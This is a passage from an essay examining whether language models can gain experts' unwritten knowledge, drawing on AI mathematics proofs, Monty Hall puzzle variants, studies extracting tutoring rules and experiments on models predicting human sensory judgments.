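Scoring also has to be quick, since training needs so many scores. Lean makes even very long work easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement of the result is nine lines long. A mathematician who trusts Lean needs to read only those nine lines to know what the computer has confirmed.

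OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October results, doesn't explain how the company trained the model, so the link between scored practice and these proofs is an inference. The physics test gives it some indirect support. Two weaker systems, one from Google and one from the Chinese developer of GLM 5.3, tried the black-hole problem with web access. Both used the published paper's formulas unchanged, although those formulas hold only in five dimensions. A beginner who had read the paper might make the same mistake. These systems differ from Astra in size and many other ways besides practice, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

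Models also learn a lot from reading. With web search switched off, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems. Some of the problems depend on formulas and notation that a person would have to look up, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have in effect memorised much of the physics literature.

If this explanation is right, Collins was correct that contribution takes practice. But the theory didn't account for a program getting that practice without joining a laboratory or a department, at least for work that consists of symbols. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that has only read, which might be no more able to contribute than Collins was.

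### Were these fields hypernormal all along?

Collins and Thorne's answer is that where computers do generate contributory knowledge, "those domains must be close to being hypernormal domains". On that reasoning, the proof of VP ≠ VNP shows only that the field was more settled than it looked.

The defence is circular if "must" means that a machine's success is enough to show that a field is hypernormal. No success could then count against the theory, and nobody could use the theory to predict where a machine will succeed.

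It need not be, because the definition of hypernormal science includes things a sociologist could measure without any machine. Before an AI system tries an open problem, specialists could say how they would approach it and what answer they expect. In a hypernormal field, their replies should be nearly the same, and so should those of recent PhD graduates from different departments. Results should also arrive roughly in proportion to the people and money devoted to the search.

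Nobody seems to have made these measurements for the fields in question, but the history of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that includes the VP ≠ VNP problem, offers some evidence. The best-known plan for separating the permanent from the determinant, Geometric Complexity Theory, relied on advanced algebra and geometry. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The machine therefore didn't follow the field's standard procedure for this problem, if there was one.

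AI has also overturned an assumption that a field shared, whereas solving a set puzzle is supposed to take such assumptions for granted. A logical formula with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2^*n* possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that for a standard type of formula, every method of finding out whether some setting makes the formula true takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers derived many other results from this hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, with a version in Lean. The new method has an exponent of about *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero once *n* is large enough.

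Other details favour Collins and Thorne. Diagonalization is an old technique, and Leech and colleagues doubt that the zeta-function proof contains much that is original, since its stated contribution is to make two existing methods work together. Perhaps a solver that has read everything can get a long way by combining known tools. But human mathematicians constantly do this too, and although most proofs look like combinations of known tools in hindsight, somebody still had to see that those two methods would fit together.

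The physics test fits the theory much better. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result, and compare them to exercises for new graduate students. They had asked for problems whose answers a program could check, and told contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. The way they chose the problems, rather than how well the machines did, makes it fair to call this puzzle-solving. They also knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that an AI system had made on its own.

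Mathematics is harder to classify because mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a proof but often disagree about how to look for one, or about which conjectures are true. Chess players likewise agree on what checkmate is but argue about openings, and Collins and Thorne's comparison with game-playing machines depends only on fixed rules. If fixed rules for recognising a solution are enough to make a field hypernormal, then mathematics qualifies, and the exception includes problems that nobody could solve for more than forty years. If a hypernormal field must also have settled methods and require no creativity, much of complexity theory doesn't seem to qualify.

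P versus NP allows a fair test of this because it is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he still believes the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all. Anyone who wants to rely on hypernormality could say now whether it covers P versus NP. A larger test could build on OpenAI's October release, for which the company tried about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. Specialists could rate how settled the methods are for the next such batch, before seeing which problems the model solved, to test whether their ratings predict its successes.

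### Solving and understanding

A different objection is that models do solve hard problems, but that this is not the point of mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, raised it in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. The medallists fear that if companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, those solutions will no longer lead to understanding.

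The declaration criticises the goals that companies choose. It concedes that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, and it even refers to "AI-conceived ideas". It does not claim that the solved problems were routine, so it does not support the hypernormal defence. It also does not deny that a model might understand what it proves.

The medallists do not grant that a solution completes a mathematician's job. If that job includes making ideas clear to others, a correct but unreadable proof is only part of a contribution. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, yet having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

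The same gap can close quickly, though, when people explain what a model has found. Within days of the model's proof against the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's for understanding the argument. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for the classic problem of connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, which they had checked and then made simpler and clearer.

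In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too long for any individual to absorb fully. It's a good example of mathematicians accepting such a proof, but it doesn't answer the worry about speed, because they had decades to get used to it.

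### Where models have contributed

Models have so far contributed most clearly to work whose output is symbolic and easy to check. Disproofs can be the easiest to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its present form from 1939, concerns functions that move the points of space around according to polynomial rules. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the function never folds or crushes the space around a point. The conjecture was that another polynomial function can always undo a function that passes this test. A single function that passes the test but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone with algebra software can check such an example. Models are not limited to finding counterexamples, however, since these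 made up only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

A proof takes more effort to check when it is written only in ordinary mathematical prose. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

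Models have also had many chances to succeed. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63 per cent of its 372 results as full solutions, which is about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent, so the attempts were spread across thousands of problems. An earlier project succeeded more often but made smaller advances. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. One of the mathematicians thought that an expert could have matched any single result in a few months.

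A low success rate does little harm when a check can pick out the successes and the failures waste only computing time. Astra got 49 of the more routine physics problems right with one run at each, so it didn't need repeated attempts there, though it could write programs and correct its own work during a run.

Choosing what to work on has no such check. When Chandra and colleagues asked AI systems to propose new physics problems, the systems dwelt on details that a physicist would probably find dull. They were also poor at abandoning a problem that was too hard for an easier one of equal interest. This is the researchers' impression, which they have not measured. But the explanation from practice would predict it, because no program can score whether a question was worth asking, and a field may need years to find out.

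## Can a model learn what experts never wrote down?

Scored practice seems to help models do mathematics, but it needs a program that can check the result. Much of an expert's working knowledge can't be checked this way, and some of it is missing from books only because nobody has stated it. This unstated knowledge is called relational tacit knowledge, and one example is the nurses' pattern of warning signs before Militello wrote it down. A text-trained model ought to acquire it more easily than bodily or collective knowledge, because people can state it. But until somebody does, the model must do without it or work it out from other material.

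### The laser on the bench

Collins's own example comes from the laser he studied at the start of his career, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It works by sending a pulse of high-voltage current through gas at ordinary air pressure. The pulse comes from a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. In Collins and Thorne's account, the capacitor was about the size of a car battery, and a lead connected it to the upper electrode. Scientists who built the laser from a circuit diagram naturally put this heavy object on the bench and ran the lead up to the electrode, but their lasers didn't work.

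Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy what they saw there. That group mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. A short lead has low inductance, meaning it opposes changes in current only weakly. For a given voltage, doubling the inductance halves the rate at which the current pulse builds up. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but not how long the wires are.

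A builder who copied the frame could succeed without knowing any of this. Collins and Thorne think whoever first turned the capacitor upside down probably had inductance in mind, but those who followed were just keeping to a local tradition. Laser builders generally came to understand only later why one tradition worked and the other didn't, and to describe the difference in terms of inductance.

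No model could have learned the trick from the diagrams, because a laser that worked and a laser that failed had the same diagram. But books on electricity already explained that inductance slows a fast pulse, so a builder might have learned to keep the lead short from a model trained on those books, even if no paper about the laser mentioned it. We can't find out by testing a current model, because the story of the lead has been in print for decades. A fair test would use a model trained only on text from before the laser's invention.

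### From talk to text

Collins and Thorne treat experts' short lead over the written record as a normal stage in the life of scientific knowledge. An idea or technique starts with one or a few people, who discuss it with colleagues, often beside the equipment. Most new ideas go no further. If an idea survives, people begin to write parts of it down, first in informal messages and later in preprints and journals. Agreement grows until the idea is safe enough for others to apply without questioning it. Scientists put some of their tacit knowledge into words along the way, but never all of it, and new techniques keep bringing new unwritten knowledge.

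Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that a machine which joins a scientific inquiry late misses the hardest part. In the 1980s, people credited a program called BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but the original discovery also required astronomers to separate data from noise and settle what counted as a result.

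A model's answers should therefore be patchy until specialists nearly agree, and sound after that. In 2025, Collins and Thorne tested a settled question by asking several models whether vaccines cause autism, and every answer was no. They plan to keep asking in case a new US government research effort on autism changes the literature and, with it, the models' answers.

Collins and Thorne think that models improve mainly because people write more, especially when a model suddenly gets better at one kind of question. They think that by then people have usually written out the answer, or developers have corrected the model by hand, so the jump doesn't show that the model has gained a new general ability to reason.

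Collins and Thorne's main evidence is the Monty Hall problem. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because box B has a 2/3 chance of holding the car and box A has only 1/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still gave the standard answer. A year or so later, it got the glass-door version right. Collins and Thorne presume that either the model was trained on online discussions of Fraser's puzzle or somebody at the company fixed the error.

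Collins then tried a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. The theory has trouble explaining this, because it's unlikely that anybody had discussed that puzzle online. If the model did learn from discussion of glass doors, it learned something more general than the answer, perhaps to look for any clue to where the car is. Collins and Thorne admit that how ChatGPT did this "remains a puzzle".

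### A goat after the apocalypse

In late April 2025, researchers gave 20 models a question they believed nobody had discussed. After an apocalypse, a few survivors play the Monty Hall game with the usual one car and two goats. The contestant picks box A, and the host opens box C to show a goat. Should the contestant switch boxes?

All 20 models advised switching to box B. Some mentioned the apocalypse but dismissed it, and Claude replied that "the math remains the same". None mentioned that a survivor might want a goat more than a car.

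Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and then asked them the new question. They received fourteen replies and excluded four, two because they gave a choice with no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat, which gives milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one. But two people thought the remaining boxes had equal chances, and one wanted to switch to box C, where the goat was already visible.

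The exclusions don't explain the result, since 10 out of 14 is still very different from none out of 20. The comparison was also uneven because the people had just been through the original puzzle, so the apocalypse stood out as the one thing that had changed. The models saw only the new question, and puzzles are full of details that a solver is supposed to ignore. The 20 models also weren't 20 independent tries, because 14 of them came from four companies. All 20 are now more than 18 months old.

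The models also probably had the knowledge, since people have written plenty about what livestock is worth when the fuel runs out. Collins and Thorne don't report asking the models directly whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car, which would have shown whether the models lacked the knowledge or just failed to use it here.

The researchers expected models to pass within a year or two if the paper was published and discussed, or sooner if developers intervened. A later success would therefore prove little, because people who believe models are getting better at reasoning would also predict it. A better test would give each new generation of models a new, unpublished puzzle. If Collins and Thorne are right, newer models should fail these puzzles about as often as older models failed theirs. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a series, or even a rerun of the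 apocalypse question.

### When a famous answer swamps a changed question

A model can also go wrong because people have written too much about something. Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases where a model gives the famous answer to a question that somebody has changed. Their examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand, who asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment in which a cat in a box has an even chance of being alive. In Anand's version, the cat was dead before it went into the box, but GPT-4o still put the probability that it was alive at 50 per cent. Anand also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. The model gave a complicated series of crossings like the solution to the original puzzle, in which the farmer also has a wolf and a cabbage.

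This probably happens because training does far more to teach common distinctions than rare ones. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 passages about a cat in such a box concern a living cat and continue with "50%", and that one concerns a dead cat and continues with "zero". A model that always gives "50%" a probability of 0.999 incurs an average penalty of about 0.008, so learning to notice the word "dead" could reduce the penalty by at most that much. Learning an equally difficult but common distinction, where the model is otherwise split evenly between two continuations, could reduce it by 0.69.

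Overshadowing and missing knowledge need different remedies. Rewording a question won't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. But when a model gives the famous answer to a similar question, it may do better if it works through the problem before answering, or if the user hides the resemblance. Collins and Thorne say their own apocalypse result could be described as overshadowing. That seems a better description than missing knowledge, since so much has been written about goats.

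In the closest later test, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave probability problems to models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on 50 textbook exercises and 59 per cent on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. The models were nearly perfect on well-known paradoxes, with one exception, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent when the researchers retold the same problems as different stories.

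One of the problems was a Monty Hall game with two sheep and a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a lot for its return, so the contestant wants that sheep, not the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He picks at random from the other doors that hide a sheep, opens one, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

The contestant's door was equally likely to hide the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. It can't hide the ordinary sheep, which the host has shown. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had two sheep to choose from and showed the ordinary one with probability 1/2. These two possibilities have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the contestant has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay.

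Several models said "switch". They didn't lack any unwritten knowledge about sheep, because the question stated outright which prize the contestant wanted.

Reasoning mode raised accuracy on the misleading problems for almost every company's model. The versions with and without reasoning presumably learned from much the same human writing, so a better written record is unlikely to explain the gain. The best performer, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 per cent on the misleading problems, which Avena and colleagues had reworded or invented so that models wouldn't recognise them. That score doesn't fit Collins and Thorne's prediction that models fail on new kinds of questions. But 20 problems is a small sample, and some of the stronger models recognised reworded puzzles and named the originals.

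### How records can give away an unstated rule

Records of what experts did can contain rules that the experts never stated. Suppose a model trains on thousands of charts from a neonatal unit. Nurses stop a baby's feeds in 5 per cent of shifts overall, but in 80 per cent of the shifts when the baby's waist has grown and its colour has changed. No chart states this rule, and nobody has interviewed the nurses about it. A model that predicts from the overall rate alone receives a penalty of 3.0 for each entry that records stopped feeds. A model that has learned the connection with the two signs receives a penalty of only 0.22 when both are present. Training reduces this penalty, so it pushes the model towards the nurses' pattern.

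This works only if the charts record both the signs and the decision. The laser's circuit diagrams did not do this for the length of the lead. The model may also learn the wrong pattern. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses until researchers found it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data.

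The philosopher Budding argues that language models can acquire "tacit knowledge" in a sense that Martin Davies, also a philosopher, defined in 1990. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written inside it but it has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour. If the rule is written inside it, as a line of code in an old-fashioned program, Davies counts the knowledge as explicit. Merely behaving as if it followed the rule isn't enough for tacit knowledge. A program that tells cats from dogs might be using the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils, and its correct answers don't show which.

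Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding thinks some language models do, and cites experiments in which researchers located the numbers inside a model that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and changed them so that the model placed it in Berlin. Afterwards the model also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit changed related answers that the researchers had not touched, which suggests that a single structure was behind all of them. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

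Davies uses "tacit" to describe how a system stores a rule, while Collins uses it for knowledge that people haven't put into words. The location of the Eiffel Tower is in guidebooks, so for Collins it is explicit knowledge, but a language model that stores it in its parameters can know it tacitly in Davies's sense. Budding's argument therefore supports the idea that training on text can give a model rules that nobody programmed into it, but it doesn't show that those rules include anything experts haven't put into words.

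Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no set of readable rules could capture everything a language model does. In Cheng's account, the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s failed because experts couldn't state what they knew, while language models succeed because they store such knowledge in their parameters without anyone having to state it. A complete set of rules for a model would amount to an expert system, and Cheng concludes that it can't exist because expert systems are weaker than language models. But the expert systems people actually built were weak, which doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be.

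Cheng also disagrees with Collins about why people can't state some of their knowledge. In Cheng's view, the things a skilled person attends to all depend on one another, so no list of separate if-then rules, however long, could capture the skill. If that were true of all expertise, nobody could usefully turn an expert's behaviour into a short list of instructions. An experiment with mathematics tutors tested roughly this claim.

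### Rules from tutors' replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses excerpts from real online lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ends with the child making a mistake, such as saying that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. Each is paired with both the reply from the child's tutor, who was a novice, and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. The novice answered the cookie mistake with "That was a good try" and a point for responding, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

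The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors, using the same family of methods as Militello. They turned the interviews into three steps: work out what kind of error the child has made, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, with both replies to each mistake, and asked it to extract how the experts think. It produced eight steps for the tutor: find the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one set of rules without seeing any excerpts, and another from the excerpts but limited to three steps.

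The researchers tested these rules with 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read one set of rules, or none, and then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Rules the novices read | Number of novices | Gap to the experts, in points | 95% confidence interval |
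|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Written by the model without excerpts | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Drawn from excerpts, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Stated by the experts in interviews | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Drawn from excerpts, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

Novices who read the experts' own rules closed about half the gap, and those who read the eight steps closed all of it. The intervals are wide, so this doesn't prove that the eight-step group was as good as the experts. There is stronger evidence that the eight steps helped more than the experts' own rules did. They left a gap 0.52 points smaller, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce.

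GPT-4o judged replies that followed rules GPT-4o had written, which could have biased the scores. Cho and colleagues had a model from another company, Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again and got similar results. They also asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. They did not test whether a child would learn anything from the replies.

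The advantage over the experts' own rules was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The eight steps left a gap 0.82 points smaller for caring, but the difference for usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. About 60 per cent of the replies from people who read the eight steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent from people who read the rules the model wrote without excerpts.

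The experts' framework includes encouraging the student, so "praise the child's effort" hardly seems like knowledge that experts couldn't put into words. But the framework lists encouragement as one of many options, whereas the eight steps call for it near the start of every reply. The novices may have benefited from a clearer instruction rather than from unwritten knowledge that the model uncovered.

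Another experiment supports this reading. GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using different guides. A college's general tips on correcting students, which have nothing to do with mathematics, scored about as well overall as the eight-step rules drawn from excerpts, and higher for caring. The rules beat the tips by 0.40 points on usefulness, so the model had extracted something about teaching mathematics that the tips lacked. But on that measure they beat what the experts had said in their interviews by only 0.17 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice on caring was therefore already in print, and the experts had stated most or all of the useful advice in their interviews.

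The method still has some value because it combined both kinds of advice in one short list, using records that many organisations already keep and no interview. The excerpts mattered too, at least for GPT-4o. Rules drawn from only one to three excerpts gave inconsistent results, and quality rose and then levelled off as the model was given more. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, didn't benefit from its own rules and did better with the experts' rules.

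With two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the rules written without excerpts did about as well as the others. These models may have already learned from their general training text how good tutors respond. Their training data may also have included the original study of the tutors, which came out in October 2023, more than a year before that data ends. GPT-4o's training data ends just before the study came out. If the newer models benefited from the study, that would be a small example of what Collins and Thorne describe, in which a model improves because somebody wrote the knowledge down.

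The experiment also differed from ordinary training on text. GPT-4o was given a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, side by side, and was prompted to look for the expert's way of thinking. Written sources rarely contain such direct comparisons. The result shows that a capable model can derive usable rules from examples of expert behaviour once someone has collected them. How much of this happens unprompted during training on a vast mixture of text is still an open question.

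### Collecting know-how at work

Some software designers are trying to collect unwritten knowledge as people work. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a system in which each employee has an AI assistant that keeps a private record of the decisions and reasons that come up while they use it. If an employee runs into a problem that a colleague solved three months earlier, the employee's assistant can get the reasoning and the colleague's name from the colleague's assistant, without the two people having to speak.

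Sundaresan argues that most know-how goes unshared without anyone intending to hide it. People don't know who could use what they know, nobody asks, and they are too busy to write it up. Teams also invent their own names for things, so a search using one team's terms misses what another team has recorded. Assistants that listen, translate and search would help with all of these problems. They would help less with deliberate secrecy, which workplace research has found to be common, because people who hide things from colleagues can also hide them from a shared assistant.

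The designer must also decide where to keep the records. A single company store is easier to search, but employees may say less if the employer can see everything. Sundaresan therefore leaves each person's records on their own system, which makes them unavailable when that system is offline. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. In one study Sundaresan cites, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing.

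Sundaresan adopts Collins's categories and expects such a system to capture only the relational tacit knowledge that comes up in conversation with an assistant. The system has a working prototype, but so far no one has measured whether it helps anyone. Some teams at one company use a similar shared memory for coding assistants, but the company hasn't yet evaluated its usefulness either.

A system like this might have saved the laser builders some trouble if the person who first turned the capacitor upside down had told an assistant why. The builders who merely copied the frame had no reason to mention the length of the lead, and a photograph of their laser would have helped a newcomer more than a record of what they typed.

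## How much of what the body and senses know comes through in words?

A text-trained model can sometimes work out a rule that experts never stated, if their records contain the right clues. Somatic tacit knowledge, the knowledge of a trained body, is harder to acquire because even a complete written account may not convey it. In the standard example, physicists can describe how a bicycle stays upright, but nobody learns to ride one by reading that description.

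### The formula and the fall

Polanyi gave a rule for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who starts to tip should steer towards the side they are falling to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt. The rule comes from ordinary mechanics. For small angles, the radius that balances a tilt is

r ≈ v² / (gα)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and α is the tilt in radians. At 5 metres per second, a tilt of 5 degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and a tilt of 10 degrees for one of about 15 metres. Polanyi thought that cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. He appears to have been wrong about that, so a correct formula for a task need not describe how people do it.

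A beginner who has memorised the formula will still fall off, because the bicycle tips over before anyone can do the calculation. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Breaking News* (2011), Collins says that no human can ride by the formula but that a robot "with much faster reactions" might. He therefore attributes somatic knowledge to the limits of human bodies rather than the limits of description. If bicycles toppled slowly enough, people might be able to ride them by following written instructions.

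Collins applies this only to balance. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010) explains in a discussion of his book that riding a bicycle in traffic also requires collective tacit knowledge, because unspoken road conventions differ from place to place.

Cheng rejects Collins's account of the bicycle, holding that if-then rules cannot capture a skill even in principle. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones at that point, which depends on how deep the blade has gone. That depth depends on how hard he pushed, which depended on the previous angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that faster calculation would not help with a skill like this.

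This is a good argument against lists of if-then rules, but not against description in general. The bicycle formula relates speed, tilt and radius in one line, and sets of equations can describe variables that affect one another. Cheng's case is stronger for the butcher, because nobody has equations for the joints of a particular ox. Cheng points out that robots learned to handle objects well through imitation and trial and error, after hand-written rules had repeatedly failed. Collins could be right about balance even if no one ever writes a usable formula for butchery.

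Reading won't teach a person to ride a bicycle, but bodily knowledge includes sensation as well as movement. A model might describe the feel of a needle entering a vein by repeating what nurses have written. It might also predict how people would judge a sensation it has never had, which takes more than repetition, but neither ability would let it insert the needle.

### Predicting what people hear, see and taste

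*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three GPT models could predict how similar people find pairs of sounds, colours or tastes. The models received only text, such as the frequencies of two notes or the codes that web pages use for colours. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's ratings. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour. The correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that makes a violin sound unlike a flute.

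The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed at only 0.63. Marjieh and colleagues had no comparable figure for taste or timbre, so they could not tell how much of the shortfall on those two came from the models rather than from disagreement among people.

The models also reproduced a peculiarity of hearing. Two notes an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, sound more alike to Western listeners than notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave. To test whether the models were looking up frequencies in a memorised table of musical notes, the researchers shifted every frequency at random by a tenth of a semitone. GPT-4's ratings still correlated strongly with people's, at 0.95. GPT-4 could still have calculated the frequency ratios and applied what textbooks say about octaves,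 but that would also be a way of learning about hearing from text.

Colour codes also reveal a lot about how similar colours are, because similar colours usually have similar numbers. Marjieh and colleagues therefore replaced the codes with colour names, and the correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. When they gave GPT-4 only the words that people associated with each colour, the correlation was still 0.53.

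Images added surprisingly little. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but it improved on the older models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour. Showing it the actual colours produced a correlation of 0.77, slightly lower than giving it the colour codes.

A later experiment found some benefit from images. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), students rated how strongly they associated 71 colours with 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". GPT-4 rated the same pairs using colour codes. When the researchers combined ten attempts, its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.73 on average. A version given images of the colours reached 0.76, which was not reliably better. Given both the image and the code, it reached 0.80, below the 0.93 correlation between groups of students.

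Comparing versions of GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of images, because OpenAI has not disclosed how else the versions differ. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore tested two small models of the same size and design, one trained on text and the other on text and images. The text-only model scored 0.39 and the text-and-image model scored 0.50. The second model was also shown the colours during the test, so some of its advantage may have come from that rather than from its training.

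These predictions were good enough for choosing chart colours. The researchers coloured unlabelled bar charts using ratings from the GPT-4 version given both colour and code, then asked people to match each bar to a concept. People got 81 per cent right, compared with 66 per cent for an earlier group shown colours chosen from human ratings.

### Where movement drops out

Similarity between colours is a favourable test for text-trained models because people write so much about colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered a wider range of bodily and sensory experience. They used ratings of 4,442 words from two large surveys, which asked, for example, how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it by smell or by moving the torso. They put the same questions to four models from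 2023: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. The models' initial responses stated that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each word.

Even two people don't agree perfectly, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other.

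| What the ratings were about | Comparisons (four models on every scale) | Comparisons where the model was not clearly worse than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar features | 28 | 16 |
| The senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement of parts of the body | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement, while the text-only models had none. But the failures were partial, since GPT-4's averaged ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how pleasant a word is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. A later comparison, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), also found that larger models came closer to people on the senses, although GPT-4o rated touch and hearing too high.

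Training on images seems to explain part of GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people connect with sight, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences in improvement. When Gemini was compared with PaLM, the figure was only 26 per cent. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain some of the improvement they credit to images.

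Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the results were worst for movement. People may rarely describe their movements, or a concept such as "grasp" may depend on having used a hand. If the second reason were the whole explanation, further training on words and numbers should not help much.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that training GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 words made it group words by their links to the senses and movement much more as people do. On a test set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's groupings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A second copy, trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses, also improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

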